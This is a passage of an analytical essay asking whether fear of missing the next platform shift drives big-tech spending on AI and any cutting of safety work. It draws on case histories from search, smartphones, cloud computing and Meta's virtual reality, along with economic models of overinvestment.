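# Fear of Missing the Next Platform Shift as a Driver of Corporate AI Racing

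## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Fear of missing the next platform shift is one explanation for the size and speed of corporate investment in artificial intelligence. On this account, technology companies that were late to web search, smartphones or cloud computing remember what they lost, and now spend heavily on AI to avoid being late again. A stronger version adds that the hurry leaves less time and money for making AI systems safe. In *AI eats the world*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) put planned 2026 capital expenditure (capex, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at $700 billion, more than twice what the world's telecoms companies spend in a year.

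### Platforms and platform shifts

In *Mobile Computing*, the economists Bresnahan and Greenstein define a computing platform as a base of compatible components on which firms and users build applications. Windows is an example. Microsoft supplies the operating system, thousands of other companies write programs for it, and people buy Windows PCs largely to run those programs. A platform shift is a change in the base technology that companies build other products on and reach users through. Evans counts one every ten to fifteen years, from mainframes to PCs, the web, smartphones and now generative AI.

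The move from PCs to smartphones is the shift that today's executives know best. In the PC era, most people used software on Windows machines. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, Google followed with Android phones, and within a few years users and developers had moved to touch-screen devices with new operating systems. PCs did not disappear, but Microsoft's share of all computers sold, including phones, collapsed. Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner’s Curse* attributes the failures of Nokia and Microsoft, which entered the touch-screen market late, to their mistaken belief that dominance of the old technology gave them a head start in the new one.

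Incumbent firms often have trouble seeing the danger that a new technology poses. *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1999), a study of thirty years of the industry, found that new platforms first served new kinds of customers and only later challenged the established platforms. The iPhone challenged BlackBerry in this way, winning over consumers while BlackBerry served businesses.

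Controlling a platform is profitable for several reasons that reinforce one another. One is network effects. Users attract developers, whose applications attract more users, so an early lead tends to grow. Bresnahan and Greenstein partly attribute Google's decision to buy Android, rather than develop its own system from scratch, to these effects. Delay would have given Apple more time to benefit from them, perhaps until no second entrant could succeed.

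Switching costs then keep users on the platform they already have. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2025), found that smartphone owners are unlikely to switch between Apple and Android, so a business that wants to reach all of them has to go through both Apple and Google.

Default settings have a less visible effect, because many people keep whatever search engine their phone came with. Google paid more than $26 billion for default placement in 2021, and in August 2024 a US federal judge ruled that the agreements had helped it to monopolise search illegally, as Bloomberg's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults* (2024) reported. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, which owns the rival search engine Bing, described being trapped in a "vicious cycle" in which "defaults get reinforced" (quoted by PPC Land).

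The owner of an app store can also set the rules for developers. Apple requires them to submit every app for approval and to share revenue. The CMA reported in July 2025 that developers faced commissions of up to 30% on in-app purchases, unpredictable app reviews by the store owner, and search rankings that might favour the owner's own apps. Apple gave the regulator commitments on app review and ranking in April 2026, according to the CMA's *Apple's mobile platform*, and the regulator was still consulting that autumn on access to the iPhone's contactless-payment technology.

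It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. Evans thinks the leading models are close to interchangeable for most general uses and sees no network effects among them. If he is right, coming second in AI harms a company much less than coming second in smartphones did, and managers who reason from the smartphone era are drawing the wrong lesson. *AI Eats the World* (Evans and Torenberg, 2025) also leaves open the possibility that AI is closer to electricity than to another platform shift. These doubts are relevant to whether the fear leads managers to spend too much, but they do not refute the claim, which is about what managers fear.

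### The four links

The claim is a chain, and any link in it can fail while the others hold:

1. Managers remember past platform shifts.
2. The memory raises their threat perception about AI, meaning their sense that the change will bring losses they cannot control.
3. The threat makes them spend more, or sooner, than they otherwise would.
4. The haste reduces safety work.

Executives' memories of earlier platform shifts are easy to find but prove little by themselves. Brady and Gordon (2024), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella is facing the AI arms race with urgency*, note that Nadella lived through four platform shifts in 32 years at Microsoft, and they quote him as saying that "there is no God-given right to exist" for a company with nothing relevant to offer. But the journalists make the connection between his history and his urgency, and they qualify it with "may". A memo or email written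 before a spending decision that cited an earlier miss as a reason for it would be much better evidence. If executives mention past misses only in speeches and interviews after committing the money, the memory looks more like a justification than a cause.

Remembering past platform shifts need not alarm managers. In the summer of 2025 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, answered worries about the company's slow start in AI by telling staff, in remarks that Stratechery quotes, "We've rarely been first." There had been a PC before the Mac and a smartphone before the iPhone. Cook was drawing on the same history as Nadella and took comfort from it. If past losses cause the alarm, companies that lost an earlier shift should be more alarmed than companies that won it, provided that AI threatens their businesses equally. Apple and Microsoft fit this pattern, but it is hard to find companies that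 face an equal threat, since a chatbot is a more obvious substitute for a search engine than for a phone. Equal alarm among past winners and losers would count against the link, as would alarm that depends only on how much business a company could lose to AI. Google is a harder case because it did well out of smartphones and has still committed heavily to AI. The threat to its search advertising may explain this better than any memory of defeat.

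To show that a threat drives a company's spending, one needs some idea of what the company would have spent without it. Evidence for the claim would include a jump in investment after a rival's launch but before any change in customer orders. It would also include approval of projects that fail the company's usual test of return because the company considers standing still riskier (Sundar Pichai of Google has made a public remark of this kind about underinvesting). Capital spending that closely follows signed contracts would be evidence against the claim, as would heavy spending by companies that aren't worried. Amazon is among the four big spenders in Evans's count, even though its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was saying in 2025 that it was "so early right now in AI". Executives who sound calm in public can still be worried in private.

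The last link is safety corner-cutting, which means giving safety less time, money or authority than the organisation would have given it without competitive pressure. Evidence for this link would include laboratories shortening their tests when a rival announced a release, or moving safety staff to product work. The link would lose support if safety effort held steady or grew as competition increased. Theoretical models allow either result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism in models of AI races. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) derives nearly the opposite for a market in which one provider supplies a language model and many firms build competing products on it. Competition leads those firms to invest more in safety, generally more than would be best for the industry or for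 society, although it also cuts the profits that fund this investment. The result probably depends largely on who would be harmed by an accident. A firm has a commercial reason to invest in safety that its customers can see and will pay for, but much less reason to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm others.

### Three senses of overinvestment

Overinvestment is spending beyond what serves the firm itself, the industry jointly, or society. The three come apart easily.

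Suppose two companies split a market worth $100 billion in revenue, and each can build a data centre for $30 billion. A data centre draws customers away from the other company without enlarging the market, so if only one company builds, it takes $90 billion of the revenue.

| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does not build | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| Firm builds | $60 billion | $20 billion |

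The table shows what the firm has left after paying for any data centre. Building is the better choice in both columns, so both companies build and each ends with $20 billion. Together they have $40 billion when they could have had $100 billion, so spending that was right for each firm was wasteful for the industry. Society may still gain overall if the data centres give users extra benefits worth more than the $60 billion the industry lost.

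Now suppose that a data centre attracts only $20 billion of revenue from the rival instead of $40 billion. If only the firm builds, it is left with $40 billion, when it would have kept $50 billion by not building. If both build, it is left with $20 billion, when it would have kept $30 billion by not building. Building is now a mistake for the firm itself, but a manager frightened enough to think the data centre will attract $40 billion will still build.

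The mistake in the second case therefore requires fear, but in the first case two calm and well-informed managers waste $60 billion between them without it. Mankiw and Whinston (1986) described the mechanism in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, which showed that when a new entrant causes existing firms to cut their output, entry is worth more to the entrant than to society. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* examines this in 135 US metropolitan markets, where a new radio station may mostly take listeners from other stations. Lower prices or more variety can offset the waste.

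Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, have applied similar reasoning to AI. In the model behind the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, competition raises capital spending and lowers the surplus of the whole sector. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, estimates that investment is around 1.5 times the socially efficient level. This estimate doesn't show whether any single company is spending more than is good for it, or whether anyone fears missing the next platform shift.

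### Other reasons to spend

At least five other motives could produce the same boom.

Expected profit is the most ordinary explanation for the spending. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, observe that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capex in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. They infer from this spending how large a productivity boom would be needed to justify it. This is a reasonable way to learn what investors in data centres would have to believe, but it assumes that expected profit explains the spending, so it cannot rule out fear as a cause.

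Companies may be building much of their AI capacity to meet current customer demand. Evans quotes Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, as saying it had been "almost impossible to build capacity fast enough since ChatGPT launched".

Investor pressure is harder to observe. The BIS finds that sentiment has been a major driver of US share valuations and that investors now accept less compensation for risk. A chief executive whose share price depends on hopes for AI has a reason to keep building, regardless of how the company fared in the shift to smartphones that began in 2007.

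Some executives also believe that general AI, able to do most of what people can do, is close. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published a manifesto in July 2025 on what he calls "personal superintelligence". Fortune (2025) described superintelligence as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence in every domain. Anyone who expects that soon would spend heavily even if there had never been a platform shift.

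There is also rivalry between states. Policy Circle's *US Big Tech's AI race is becoming a race for monopoly* describes the argument that China is America's main competitor and that too much regulation could make America lose the race, which the Trump administration has largely accepted. Zuckerberg used a version of this argument in August 2026, when he launched new downloadable models and complained about American restrictions that benefit "foreign labs" (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*).

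All of these motives predict high spending, and so does inherited fear. Policy Circle reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $170 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 72% more than a year earlier. That figure fits every explanation equally well. One person can also have several of these motives at once. Telling them apart requires evidence on points where their predictions differ.

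| Motive | What one would expect to see besides high spending |
|---|---|
| Inherited fear | Companies that lost an earlier shift spend more than equally exposed companies that did not |
| Expected profit | Companies drop projects when forecast returns fall |
| Present demand | Spending follows orders and slows once capacity catches up |
| Investor pressure | Spending moves with share prices and the cost of finance |
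| Belief in imminent general AI | Money goes first to research and training, including at firms with no earlier shift to remember |
| Rivalry between states | Plans change with export rules, subsidies and government contracts |

### Missing a shift and depending on someone else's platform

Commentators often treat two different fears as one. The first is that a company will miss the shift altogether and lose its customers to a technology it cannot offer. The second is that it will take part in the shift, but on terms set by a competitor that owns the platform.

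Meta's experience shows the difference between missing a platform shift and depending on another company's platform. Meta did not miss smartphones, and it became, with Google, one of the two dominant companies in digital advertising. But in a July 2024 letter explaining why Meta gives its AI models away, Zuckerberg wrote that the company must avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem", a passage that Siegler picked out as the heart of the letter. Zuckerberg also wrote that building services within the limits of what Apple would allow was one of his formative experiences. He remembers that platform shift bitterly because it left Meta dependent on Apple. Google's purchase of Android had a similar origin if Stratechery is right that Google feared Microsoft would dominate phones as it had dominated PCs.

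The two fears call for different spending. A company afraid of missing AI can invest in a partner, as Microsoft did by putting more than $13 billion into OpenAI. A company afraid of dependence wants its own models and chips, or to keep anyone else from controlling the technology. It may spend with little prospect of direct revenue. Zuckerberg said of Meta's paid access to its Llama models, in remarks reported by AppleInsider, "We're not trying to build a huge business around this." The fear of dependence is weaker if suppliers are easy to replace. The technology writer John Gruber (2024), commenting on Zuckerberg's letter, accepted the argument that language models have no "moat", meaning no lasting advantage that keeps competitors out.

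The difference may also matter for safety. A company that fears missing the shift has a reason to release products quickly, while one that fears dependence mainly needs a secure supply and can perhaps wait for it.

### The companies and the evidence

Hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run very large data centres and rent out computing. Meta spends on a comparable scale. These four companies have been through earlier platform shifts, and most of the evidence about memory of those shifts and investment concerns them.

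Frontier labs are the organisations that train the most capable AI models. Some, such as Google DeepMind, are part of a larger company, whose fear of missing a platform shift could affect them directly through budgets and launch dates. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent and were founded too late to have missed the shift to smartphones. If the fear affects them, it has to come from outside, most likely through their financing. The BIS describes arrangements in which hyperscalers and chip makers take stakes in AI labs, which in turn commit to buying chips or computing power for years ahead. A lab with such commitments needs revenue to meet them, even if its founders have no memory of missing an earlier shift.

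No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Case histories and studies of established firms show what managers learned from earlier shifts and how threatened companies behave, while executives' letters, emails and testimony come closest to showing their motives. Economic models and spending records help judge whether the investment is excessive, and in what sense. The evidence on safety comes from models of races, experiments, and what labs have done with their testing and safety staff when a competitor was close.

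## Case histories from search, mobile and cloud computing

Microsoft came late to web search, smartphones and cloud computing. It never caught Google in search, gave up on phones after an expensive purchase, and became the second-largest seller of cloud computing. Nokia, Google, Facebook, IBM and Oracle went through the same shifts from other positions. People who say that a company must not be late to AI usually have some of these cases in mind.

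### Search

Microsoft's own search staff noticed Google early. In Search Engine Land's *Former Microsoft Search Chief Bill Bliss On Early Search Missteps*, Bliss, who ran search at Microsoft's internet portal, MSN, recalls seeing Google's reach grow by about 1.5% a month around 1999 or 2000. He warned MSN's managers every six months or so, but they told him that search was not core to the business and that the competitor to beat was AOL, which sold internet access by subscription. Senior managers twice cancelled a planned MSN search toolbar. Bliss gave this account years later and it flatters him, but it is consistent with Microsoft's decisions at the time. In 2000, the company tried selling advertisements next to search results but stopped after two months, partly because executives feared that the system would take revenue from other products.

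In February 2003, Chris Payne of Microsoft's MSN division told Bill Gates and other leaders that relying on outside suppliers for search had been a mistake, according to Search Engine Watch's *Behind The Scenes Of Microsoft Takes On Google*. He asked for more than $100 million and 18 months to build a search engine, and Gates agreed. The money did not change how the company worked. *Gates vs. Google* (Vogelstein, 2005) described turf battles inside MSN and with Microsoft's six other business units. Executives' pay depended on the success of their own units, so the Windows team attached conditions to its help. Clark Gilbert, who studied newspapers' responses to the internet, used the term "routine rigidity" for a company's failure to change its ways of working when it moves money to a new technology. Gates and Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, also turned down a proposal to buy Overture,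 a pioneer of search advertising that Yahoo later bought.

By 2006 Google had an advantage of scale. That year it and Microsoft both bid to run search advertising on the social network MySpace. *Microsoft's sumo match with Google* (Fortt, 2008) explains that Google won because it could guarantee a larger audience and therefore more revenue. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, then tried to buy scale. In 2008 he offered $44.6 billion for Yahoo, raised the offer to nearly $50 billion and withdrew it after three months (CNNMoney, 2008).

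Microsoft launched Bing in 2009. By December 2010 Bing had 12% of the US search market and Google had 66.6%, while Microsoft was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter on its online business, according to eWeek's *Google, Bing Battle, Windows Phone Data Drain Marked Microsoft Week*. PBS's *Court rules Google’s search engine dominance is antitrust violation and illegal* reported that Microsoft had spent more than $100 billion improving Bing since 2009. Bing also earns advertising revenue, so that figure is not a loss, but it gives an idea of what staying in the market costs. Bing is still a distant second. Microsoft added AI to it in 2023 but barely reduced Google's share, according to Kahn (2026) in *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race*.

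Bing's late start hurt it, but Google's payments to be the default search engine also shut out competitors, according to the ruling Bloomberg reported. The two causes are hard to separate because Google's lead helped it afford the payments.

Microsoft's pursuit of Google may also have caused it to miss the next shift, to mobile. In July 2009 a technology columnist warned that Ballmer's obsession with catching Google was distracting the company from "developing a solid mobile strategy". He quoted the passage again in BetaNews' *Bing lobotomizes Yahoo Search, while Google stands by laughing*. This is one writer's opinion, but he published it before anyone knew how Microsoft's new phones would do. If he was right, regret over missing one shift can lead a company to put money and attention in the wrong place.

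### Microsoft in phones

Microsoft had a phone operating system, Windows Mobile, in 2000, seven years before the iPhone, so it had seen that phones would become computers. According to Stratechery, its mistake was to expect them to be small PCs, when touch screens and low-power chips forced every company to start again.

Microsoft took more than three years to release a proper answer to the iPhone, Windows Phone 7, which went on sale in late 2010. In the meantime it sold Windows Mobile 6.5, which eWeek's *Bing Versus Google, Windows Phone 7 Dominated Microsoft's Week* (2010) described as a placeholder meant to slow the loss of customers. According to Stratechery, Ballmer held back the iPhone and iPad versions of Office until a touch version for Windows was ready. He was protecting Windows at the expense of Office, which could have sold well on other companies' devices.

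In September 2013 Microsoft agreed to buy Nokia's phone business for about $7.2 billion, and it completed the purchase in April 2014. In July 2015, under Nadella, it wrote off $7.6 billion, slightly more than the announced price, and said it would cut up to 7,800 jobs. Quartz's *Google was seriously afraid Microsoft would dominate the smartphone market* gives Microsoft's share of the smartphone market as 1% by 2016, against 80% for Google's Android. The Nokia deal was an overinvestment from Microsoft's own standpoint, made when the phone market was already largely settled.

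### Nokia

Nokia made about half of all smartphones sold in 2007. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) links the company's collapse to fear among its top managers, whereas the familiar explanation, which Stratechery shares, is complacency. The study drew on 76 interviews with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers, and with outside experts, conducted between November 2012 and February 2014.

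Nokia knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch and had good specifications for it. When a market review found that Nokia had no touch screens in development, the chief executive forwarded the warning to his subordinates and wrote, "Please take action on this." He raised touch screens in every executive group meeting. One top manager recalled that his hair stood on end when he learned that the iPhone would run an operating system derived from the Mac's. In public, however, the chief executive said that nothing he had seen from Apple required Nokia to change its thinking, which would have made the company look complacent.

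Vuori and Huy attribute the trouble at Nokia to managers at different levels fearing different things. Top managers feared competitors and investors. Middle managers had little fear of Apple, partly because Nokia's old phones were still selling in huge numbers. They feared their superiors, several of whom had a reputation for shouting, and colleagues who might retaliate against criticism. Top managers pressed for faster results, and middle managers promised them. One middle manager said his supervisor had told people to move data points on a chart to make progress look better.

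The false reports discouraged long repairs. A top manager explained that products arrived one or two years late, but that people always described them as a month or two from completion. Managers had little reason to start a six-month repair on a phone they expected to finish in two months. Nokia kept assigning its people to new models, 40 to 50 programmes a year, while Symbian, its main operating system, went without the rebuilding it needed. Top managers could not easily detect the problem themselves because none of them had real expertise in software. They were also afraid to admit publicly that Symbian was inferior, because sales would have fallen years before a replacement was ready.

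Nokia's first touch-screen phone, the 5800, came out in 2008, about a year and a half late, though it sold well. One top manager called the N97 of 2009, Nokia's intended answer to the iPhone, a "total fiasco". Nokia's share of the smartphone market fell from 49% in 2007 to 34% in 2010, while Apple's rose from 3% to 16%. Nokia replaced its chief executive in September 2010, formed an alliance with Microsoft the following February and in 2013 agreed to sell its phone business. The company survived by turning to telecoms network equipment, a change that Vuori and Huy (2022) studied separately in *Regulating Top Managers’ Emotions During Strategy Making*.

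The 2016 study is unusually careful for a case history. Vuori and Huy asked people at several levels about the same events and checked their answers against confidential reports, emails and notes from the period. They showed their explanation to 23 of the people they had interviewed, and 21 accepted it. They also sent a summary to 331 former managers. Of the 37 who replied, 34 agreed with it, but the low response rate weakens that support. Middle managers also had an obvious reason to blame frightening bosses for a failure they had taken part in. Vuori and Huy do not claim fear was the only cause, and their comparison with Apple suggests it could not have been. Steve Jobs worried about Android and scared his staff too, but he knew the technology well enough that they could not mislead him.

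The Nokia study supports the part of the claim about AI that links threat to haste, but it casts doubt on whether haste helps. It also suggests that competitive fear might affect safety, because staff who hide delays from an impatient chief executive could hide worrying test results for the same reason.

### Google's purchase of Android

Google bought Android, then a small start-up, in 2005. Rich Miner, one of Android's founders, gave a reason in an internal email. Without an open alternative in the next few years, he wrote, "Microsoft will own the programmable handset platform". He thought Palm was dying, BlackBerry did only one thing well, and Symbian was becoming a system for Nokia alone. Quartz reported that the email came out in court in 2016, during Oracle's lawsuit against Google over its use of the Java programming language. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive at the time of the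 purchase, had testified earlier in the same dispute that Microsoft's products worried the company when the project began, according to MacSurfer's *Eric Schmidt talks Android, search revenue in Oracle-Google IP trial*. Miner's email is better evidence than Schmidt's testimony because Miner wrote it before Android succeeded and not for a courtroom.

Google acted on its fear of missing the shift to mobile with a small purchase. It reportedly paid around $50 million for Android, and Schmidt later joked that he had scarcely noticed the deal, according to *How Android came to dominate* (Krasnove and Kowitt, 2011). The purchase gave Google a way into phones if they became important, and let it decide later how much more to invest.

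Google made that decision because of the iPhone. Schmidt told the court that in 2007 Google was "under a great deal of pressure" to develop Android, and eWeek (2016) reported that this pressure led Google to use parts of Java. Oracle, which later bought Java's creator, sued Google in 2010, and the case ran until the US Supreme Court sided with Google in 2021. This is the clearest example among these cases of a company taking a risky shortcut because a rival had moved first, though the shortcut created a legal risk, not a safety risk.

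The first Android phone reached shops in October 2008, sixteen months after the iPhone. Google gave the software to phone makers for free and borrowed freely from Apple's design. In 2011 it agreed to pay $12.5 billion for the phone maker Motorola Mobility, partly to protect Android against patent suits. In 2014 it agreed to sell the phone business for $2.9 billion while keeping most of the patents. Still, Android became the most widely used phone system in the world and protected Google's search business on phones. Samsung, which had no strong system of its own, adopted Android and was seemingly the only traditional phone maker to prosper after the iPhone, according to Vuori and Huy.

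### Facebook

Facebook could see its users moving to phones, but it was slow to adapt its business. When it filed to go public in February 2012, about half of its users visited by phone each month, and the company told investors that it earned no meaningful revenue from mobile use. It had built its phone apps largely with web technology so the same code would run on every device, and the apps were slow. That September, Zuckerberg said that relying on this approach had been the company's biggest mistake.

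Facebook took about a year and a half to repair its mobile business. It rebuilt its apps for each phone system, put advertisements into the mobile news feed and bought Instagram, a photo-sharing app, in a deal announced at $1 billion. Its shares fell from $38 in May 2012 to below $18 in September. By the last quarter of 2013, ads on phones brought in more than half of its advertising revenue. Facebook also tried to take over the phone's home screen in 2013 with software called Facebook Home, which few people wanted.

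Facebook's larger loss came later, from its dependence on Apple. From April 2021 Apple required apps to ask users' permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites, which made Facebook's advertising less precise. In February 2022 Meta, as Facebook was by then called, estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. Only a successful platform of its own could have spared the company this loss, since Apple would still have controlled the iPhone even if Facebook had started on its apps earlier. This helps explain what Zuckerberg did next.

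### Cloud computing

Amazon began renting out computing through Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2006. Companies could pay by the hour for storage and processing instead of buying their own machines. IBM and Oracle, which sold to the corporate customers AWS would eventually attract, responded slowly.

Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, mocked cloud computing in 2008 as a fashionable name for things the industry already did. Oracle earned its money from database licences and maintenance contracts, and renting computing by the hour offered a cheaper way to meet some of the same needs. IBM bought SoftLayer, a hosting company, for about $2 billion in 2013. That year it lost a CIA contract worth up to $600 million to Amazon, despite bidding less. In 2019 it completed its purchase of Red Hat, a software company, for $34 billion, and focused on helping customers run programs across several companies'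 clouds. IBM never became a leading cloud provider, but it remained large and profitable. Oracle rebuilt its cloud in the second half of the 2010s and, in 2025, won a contract, valued at $300 billion in press reports, to supply OpenAI with computing. Oracle's late start did not keep it out of the AI boom, although relying on one customer is risky.

Microsoft saw the change sooner. Ray Ozzie, one of its chief technical officers, warned colleagues in October 2005 that services delivered over the internet threatened the company's business. Microsoft announced its own cloud, Azure, in 2008 and began selling it in 2010, four years after AWS. The first version suited customers poorly because developers had to write programs in a way specific to Microsoft, and many wanted to rent machines and run their existing software. Microsoft made that option fully available in 2013 and later welcomed Linux,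 the free operating system that its executives had long treated as an enemy. Azure's annual revenue passed $75 billion in the financial year ending in June 2025. Kahn reported that it was growing by 40% a year by March 2026.

Microsoft could recover in the cloud for reasons that did not apply to phones. Most large companies already bought software from its sales staff under contract. A company can also use two clouds at once, and one customer gains little from another's choice of provider, so network effects are much weaker than in phones. If Evans is right that AI models have no network effects, the cloud is a better guide than the smartphone to how much being late to AI would hurt a company.

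### Shifts that came late or not at all

Companies have also spent heavily to get in early on a platform shift that came later than they expected. Meta's work on virtual and augmented reality is the largest example. Virtual reality replaces what the user sees with a computer-generated scene, and augmented reality overlays images on the real world. Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus for about $2 billion in 2014. In a June 2015 email to colleagues, leaked in 2019, Zuckerberg argued that Facebook was vulnerable on phones because Apple and Google owned the platforms, and that it should have a stronger position in the next one. In October 2021 he renamed the company Meta, after the metaverse, a network of shared virtual spaces that he expected to succeed the mobile internet.

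Meta's Reality Labs division, which develops this technology, lost more than $70 billion between late 2020 and the third quarter of 2025 (Newsio, *Meta’s Reality Labs posts $4.4 billion loss in third quarter*, 2025). It lost $19.2 billion in 2025, including about $6 billion in the last three months (GamesBeat, *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs “metaverse” division*). In 2026, it lost $4.03 billion in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026) and $4.13 billion in the third, on third-quarter revenue of $443 million, according to a Chinese summary of Meta's results (杨, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, 2026). If the second-quarter loss was similar, the total had reached roughly $90 billion by the end of September 2026.

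In January 2026, Meta laid off about a tenth of Reality Labs' staff, closed three virtual reality studios and moved resources to AI, GamesBeat reported. Meta expects the division's losses to fall from $18–19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027. Some of the money may still pay off, because Reality Labs also makes smart glasses, which could become a common way to use AI. But the headsets have not replaced phones in the eleven years since Zuckerberg's email, and Meta still reaches most of its users through Apple's and Google's platforms.

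This is the best evidence in any of these cases that memory of an earlier shift drove spending. Zuckerberg named the company's weakness on phones as a reason before Facebook spent most of the money. No boom in customer demand explains the spending, and investors disliked it. Expected profit may also have been a motive, since a successful headset platform would have been very valuable, but Facebook's position on phones is central to the email's argument.

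Microsoft's work on augmented reality followed a similar course on a smaller scale. It announced HoloLens, a headset that places digital images over the wearer's surroundings, in January 2015, and sold the first version to developers for $3,000. Few consumers could have justified the price, and Microsoft turned to businesses and the US Army. A 2021 army contract was worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years, but soldiers who tested the headsets complained of headaches and nausea. Microsoft stopped making HoloLens in 2024, and in 2025 the defence company Anduril took over the army programme. Microsoft never published the total cost. Its motive is less certain than Meta's. HoloLens appeared just as Microsoft was losing in phones, but the timing alone does not show that fear of missing another platform drove the project.

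### How much lateness mattered

People at Microsoft and Nokia saw the change coming. Microsoft had working phone software before Apple and approved a large search project in 2003, and Nokia's chief executive was demanding touch screens a year before the iPhone. Both companies lost because they put money into organisations that could not use it well. Executives who remember these failures as a lesson in moving faster and spending more are only partly right, since pressure for speed was among the causes of Nokia's failure.

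Missing a shift was also less damaging than people often assume, at least for a company with other strong products. Microsoft lost the phone market almost completely and was still worth about $3 trillion in 2026. It might have been worth more if it had won. In 2019 Gates called losing that market to Android his greatest mistake and put the cost at $400 billion, though his estimate assumes that a better-run Microsoft would have taken Android's place, which nobody can check. Even a loss that large did not threaten Microsoft's survival, whereas Nokia's phone business had no comparable products to rely on.

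Being early has not protected Microsoft in AI either. It invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and looked like an early winner. By 2026 its consumer chatbot lagged far behind its competitors, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its work on AI models, told Kahn that catching up with the top labs would take two to three years.

The launch dates provide a better argument for hurrying. Android reached the market sixteen months after the iPhone and succeeded, while Windows Phone took more than three years and failed. Azure went on sale four years after AWS and did well. Late companies apparently had less time in markets with strong network effects, such as phones. Within that time, being late had some advantages. Google and Samsung could copy a design that Apple had already proved, and Microsoft could see which cloud services customers were buying. This is the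 option value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by delaying an irreversible investment until it knows more. Meta gave up much of that value by spending tens of billions of dollars before it knew whether people wanted headsets.

### Famous failures and hindsight

These cases cannot show how often lateness ruins a company. Writers choose Nokia because its fall was spectacular. Companies that rightly ignored a supposed platform shift rarely become business-school cases, because ignoring it had no dramatic consequences.

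A made-up example shows how much this can distort a manager's judgement. Suppose that 100 companies each hear that a platform shift is coming, that all of them wait, and that the shift is real for 20 of them. Those 20 lose $50 billion each and become famous. The other 80 lose nothing, and nobody writes about them. A manager who studies only the famous cases will conclude that waiting costs $50 billion, when the average cost is $10 billion. If investing early costs $15 billion, she will think it a bargain, although it saves only $10 billion on average. Even that figure assumes that investing early always prevents the loss.

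Real managers do not know how many of the alarms are false, and the proportion may differ for AI. If the shift were real for 40 of the 100 companies, waiting would cost $20 billion on average and the same investment would be worthwhile. A manager cannot learn from a collection of famous failures which of these situations she is in. She would need a list of companies that faced a predicted shift, compiled by someone who did not yet know how each prediction turned out, and including the companies that sensibly did nothing.

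Hindsight distorts accounts of motives as well as estimates of the odds. By 2010, when Apple was Google's main rival in phones, some accounts said that Google had developed Android to stop Apple. Fortune's *Android less about money, more about iPhone disruption* (2010) repeated this explanation but noted the odd timing, since Google had bought Android two years before the iPhone appeared. In his email, Miner named Microsoft as the threat. Within five years, people who had worked on Android or followed it closely had replaced Microsoft with Apple in their explanations of why Google developed it.

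The same thing could happen to stories about AI. An executive who committed billions because customers were asking for capacity may later say, and sincerely believe, that he was determined not to repeat his company's mistake with phones. Even interviewers as careful as Vuori and Huy cannot rule this out afterwards. Emails and memos written at the time avoid this problem, but those that become public usually do so through court cases or leaks.

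## Field and archival studies of how established firms respond

Most research on established firms and new technology is about why they spend too little on it, whereas the claim about AI is that fear makes them spend too much. If firms normally underspend, fear has to overcome that tendency first, so it helps to know why they hold back and what changes their minds. This research mostly concerns discontinuous change, which is external change that an established firm cannot meet by improving in its usual way.

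### The case that incumbents underinvest

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that a company's best customers shape how it spends its money. His main example was disk drives. Each new generation was smaller, held less data and at first suited only a new kind of computer. Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, had working 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985. It showed them to its customers, who made desktop computers and wanted more capacity, not a smaller drive. Sales forecasts were therefore low, and Seagate shelved the project. Conner Peripherals, a start-up, built a large business selling 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers before Seagate revived its project.

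In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark found a different problem among manufacturers of the machines that print circuits onto computer chips. The leading manufacturers invested in new generations of machine but still lost to newcomers. The components changed little between generations, but the way they had to work together changed a lot, and engineers who had spent years perfecting the old arrangement tended not to notice. Henderson and Kaplan list similar defeats in watches, calculators and locomotives in *Inertia and Incentives* (2005), and add that established firms' investments in very different technologies generally seem less productive than newcomers'.

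Seagate's failure was an example of resource rigidity, meaning the company did not move money, staff and attention to a new technology. Chip equipment makers did put money into new technology, but they still failed.

### How often the theory fits

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation by surveying and interviewing 79 industry experts about 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had cited as examples, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. In the theory, incumbents steadily improve their products until they overshoot what customers need. They could respond to a newcomer but don't, and the newcomer displaces them. The experts saw steady improvement in 53 of the 77 cases but overshooting in only 17, Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) reported. In almost 40% of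 cases the incumbents could not have responded, and in almost 40% no disruptive newcomer displaced them. Only seven cases fitted the theory completely, King and Baatartogtokh wrote in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*.

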